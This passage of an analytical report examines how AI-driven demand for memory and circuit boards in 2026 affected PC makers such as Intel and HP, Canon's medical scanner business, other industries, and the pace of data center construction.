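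Sales to users had weakened too. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on October 29 that PC makers were cutting their stocks to match lower sales, and that the decline had sped up over the previous two months. He blamed memory prices and availability. Intel's third-quarter PC revenue fell only 5% from a year earlier, but the company expected it to drop 20% from the third quarter to the fourth. Martin reported that Intel expected the slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027.

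Even so, an unnamed executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei that the company was "still struggling to secure enough PCB supplies", according to TechRadar. This can happen if the supply of boards for PCs falls faster than PC sales. Suppose a company needs boards for 100 laptops in 2026 and 85 in 2027. If its suppliers move capacity to AI servers and offer it enough for only 75 in 2027, it will be 10 short, even though it needs 15 fewer than the year before.

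The board shortage would reduce the company's PC sales only if it ran out of boards before it ran out of memory or willing buyers. Judging by what Intel's customers told Tan, memory and high prices limited sales more than boards did in the third quarter. Boards could become the tighter limit in 2027, particularly if memory gets easier to buy. The executive may also have been asking for more boards than the company needed, as buyers often do when they expect rationing.

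TechRadar expected large PC brands to cope best in 2027 because they have long-term contracts, and small makers of motherboards and graphics cards to cope worst. That is plausible for boards, but HP's and Dell's shipments fell more than the market average in 2026 despite their contracts, perhaps because their distributors had stocked up more heavily.

### What buyers pay for PCs and parts

Higher prices more than made up for lost PC sales in the spring. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow*, described shipments falling in the second quarter while revenue rose. HP's results for August to October show the same pattern. Revenue in its PC division rose 14% to $11.8 billion on 29% fewer machines, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). The division's operating margin fell from 5.8% to 3.0% because of memory and storage costs,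 as 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reported. The other rows below follow from those figures:

| HP's PC division | August–October 2025 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10.4 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Machines shipped (2025 = 100) | 100 | 71 |
| Revenue per machine (2025 = 100) | 100 | 161 |
| Operating margin | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Operating profit | About $600 million | About $350 million |
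| Operating profit per machine (2025 = 100) | 100 | 83 |

HP's revenue per PC rose 61%, but its profit on each one fell. The price of any particular model rose by less than 61%, because HP was selling more to businesses, which tend to buy more expensive machines. Revenue from business customers grew 23%, while revenue from consumers fell 7%. The division's revenue also includes sales of accessories and services.

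Memory went from 15% to 40% of the parts cost of a PC in a year, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). If the other parts cost the same, the memory in each PC became 3.8 times as expensive and the total parts bill rose by 42%. If parts make up three quarters of the price HP charges, that adds about 30% to the price of a given model. This rough estimate relies on a single investor site's figure, but it is well above the 15–20% increases PC makers had warned of for the second half of 2026.

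IDC thought shops with too much stock might offer discounts, though it expected prices to stay well above those of a year earlier. Such discounts would help buyers for a few months but wouldn't make the next PCs cheaper to build.

The board shortage adds far less to the price of a PC than the memory shortage does. If the bare circuit board in a $700 laptop costs $15, doubling the board's price adds about 2% to the laptop's. No PC maker had put a figure on the effect by mid-November, according to TechRadar. TechRadar expected any effect on motherboards sold separately to appear in 2027, as higher prices or fewer features.

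SSDs may get cheaper before PCs do, since spot prices for flash were already falling in November. Retail prices often fall later than spot prices because shops try to recover what they paid for their stock. Hard disks may not get cheaper along with SSDs, because data centers were still buying most of the large ones.

### Canon's medical scanners

Canon's medical business makes CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners. In mid-2026, Canon expected production delays to cost the business about ¥45 billion in sales that year. A troubled change of production software and a fire at a supplier caused the delays. Canon planned to return to normal production in September and catch up in the fourth quarter.

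From August, however, AI demand made it hard for Canon to buy circuit boards and the components that go on them. On October 27 Canon doubled its expected loss to about ¥90 billion, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026), which draws on Canon's results documents. The software problems were mostly over by then, so the added ¥45 billion is the best estimate of what the shortage cost. TechRadar's summary correctly attributed the doubling to the boards, but a quick reader could think the boards caused the whole ¥90 billion loss.

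Canon cut its 2026 forecast for medical sales from ¥568.2 billion to ¥522.7 billion, and for the division's operating profit from ¥22.8 billion to ¥3.6 billion. It put off the return to normal production until at least the second quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it is looking for other board suppliers, agreeing on later delivery dates with hospitals and lending them substitute machines. Some of the ¥90 billion will therefore probably be delayed rather than lost, unless hospitals buy from a competitor.

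Scanners are so expensive that Canon could surely pay several times the usual price for its boards, yet it couldn't get as many as it had planned. It had secured all the memory it needed for 2026, but higher memory prices cut its third-quarter operating profit by ¥19.8 billion, and it recovered only ¥7.8 billion of that by raising its own prices.

Canon plans to pass on more of its costs from 2027, the Chinese site 央广网 (2026) reported in *佳能明年或全线涨价*, but the article does not specify which products will cost more or by how much. Stout, in *Canon Q3 results, Nikon outlook*, wrote that camera prices could rise if memory stays expensive. Fujifilm already raised the prices of several cameras by 5–11% on September 1 because of the DRAM shortage.

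### Warnings from other industries

Car, industrial, medical, defense and telecommunications companies told the Global Electronics Association that they were waiting longer for circuit boards and having trouble getting them. The Association warned in November that the effects could rival those of the 2021 chip shortage, when carmakers had to stop assembly lines. Evertiq, which reported the warning, did not name any carmaker that has stopped a line for lack of boards or give a figure for lost sales.

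Bech also named industrial, car and defense companies as buyers that couldn't compete with AI companies on margins. His warning calls for some caution because his company, Confidee, sells boards and benefits when customers order early. He may also have exaggerated the weakness of defense buyers, because Confidee's defense orders rose 119% in the first half of 2026 and defense customers made up more than 40% of its business. Some of the ordered boards may still arrive late, however.

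European companies that lose a supplier have few local alternatives. Bech counted 182 circuit board factories left in Europe, and the board maker Kubatronik filed for insolvency in the autumn.

The Association's proposed priority order would have helped Canon, but it leaves out carmakers and most industrial companies, which could wait longer than they do now.

### Do the shortages slow AI data centers?

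Shortages probably slowed some data center projects in 2026 without stopping the overall expansion. The CPU shortage that delayed server assembly in the spring had eased by October, though Intel still couldn't meet what Tan called "extremely high AI-driven demand". But Intel and AMD were selling far more to data centers than a year earlier, so cloud companies were clearly still building quickly, at what Martin called a "breakneck pace".

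Intel's shortage mostly affects GPU servers built around Intel chips and ordinary servers, including those on which AI agents run their programs. Nvidia's large cabinets come with Nvidia's own CPUs, so their GPUs can run without Intel processors.

Long waits for boards also delay construction by less than the full length of the wait. A cloud company that orders boards a year before it needs them loses no time to a 20-week wait unless it decides to build more than it had planned or a single supplier delivers late. Smaller AI companies that order later and have no reserved supply are more likely to be delayed.

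Intel and the board makers know which orders they haven't filled, but not whether the customer had a building ready for the servers. Microsoft was already worried about unfinished buildings in late 2025. If construction was still holding up some projects in 2026, faster delivery of parts wouldn't have opened them any sooner.

High prices may have slowed construction more than parts shortages did. By TrendForce's August estimates, the large cloud companies nearly doubled their capital spending in 2026, but 47% of it went to memory. If memory's share was 10–20% in 2025, spending on everything else grew by only 17–31%. These companies may have been able to buy only about a quarter more buildings, processors and power equipment, and less if those items also became more expensive.
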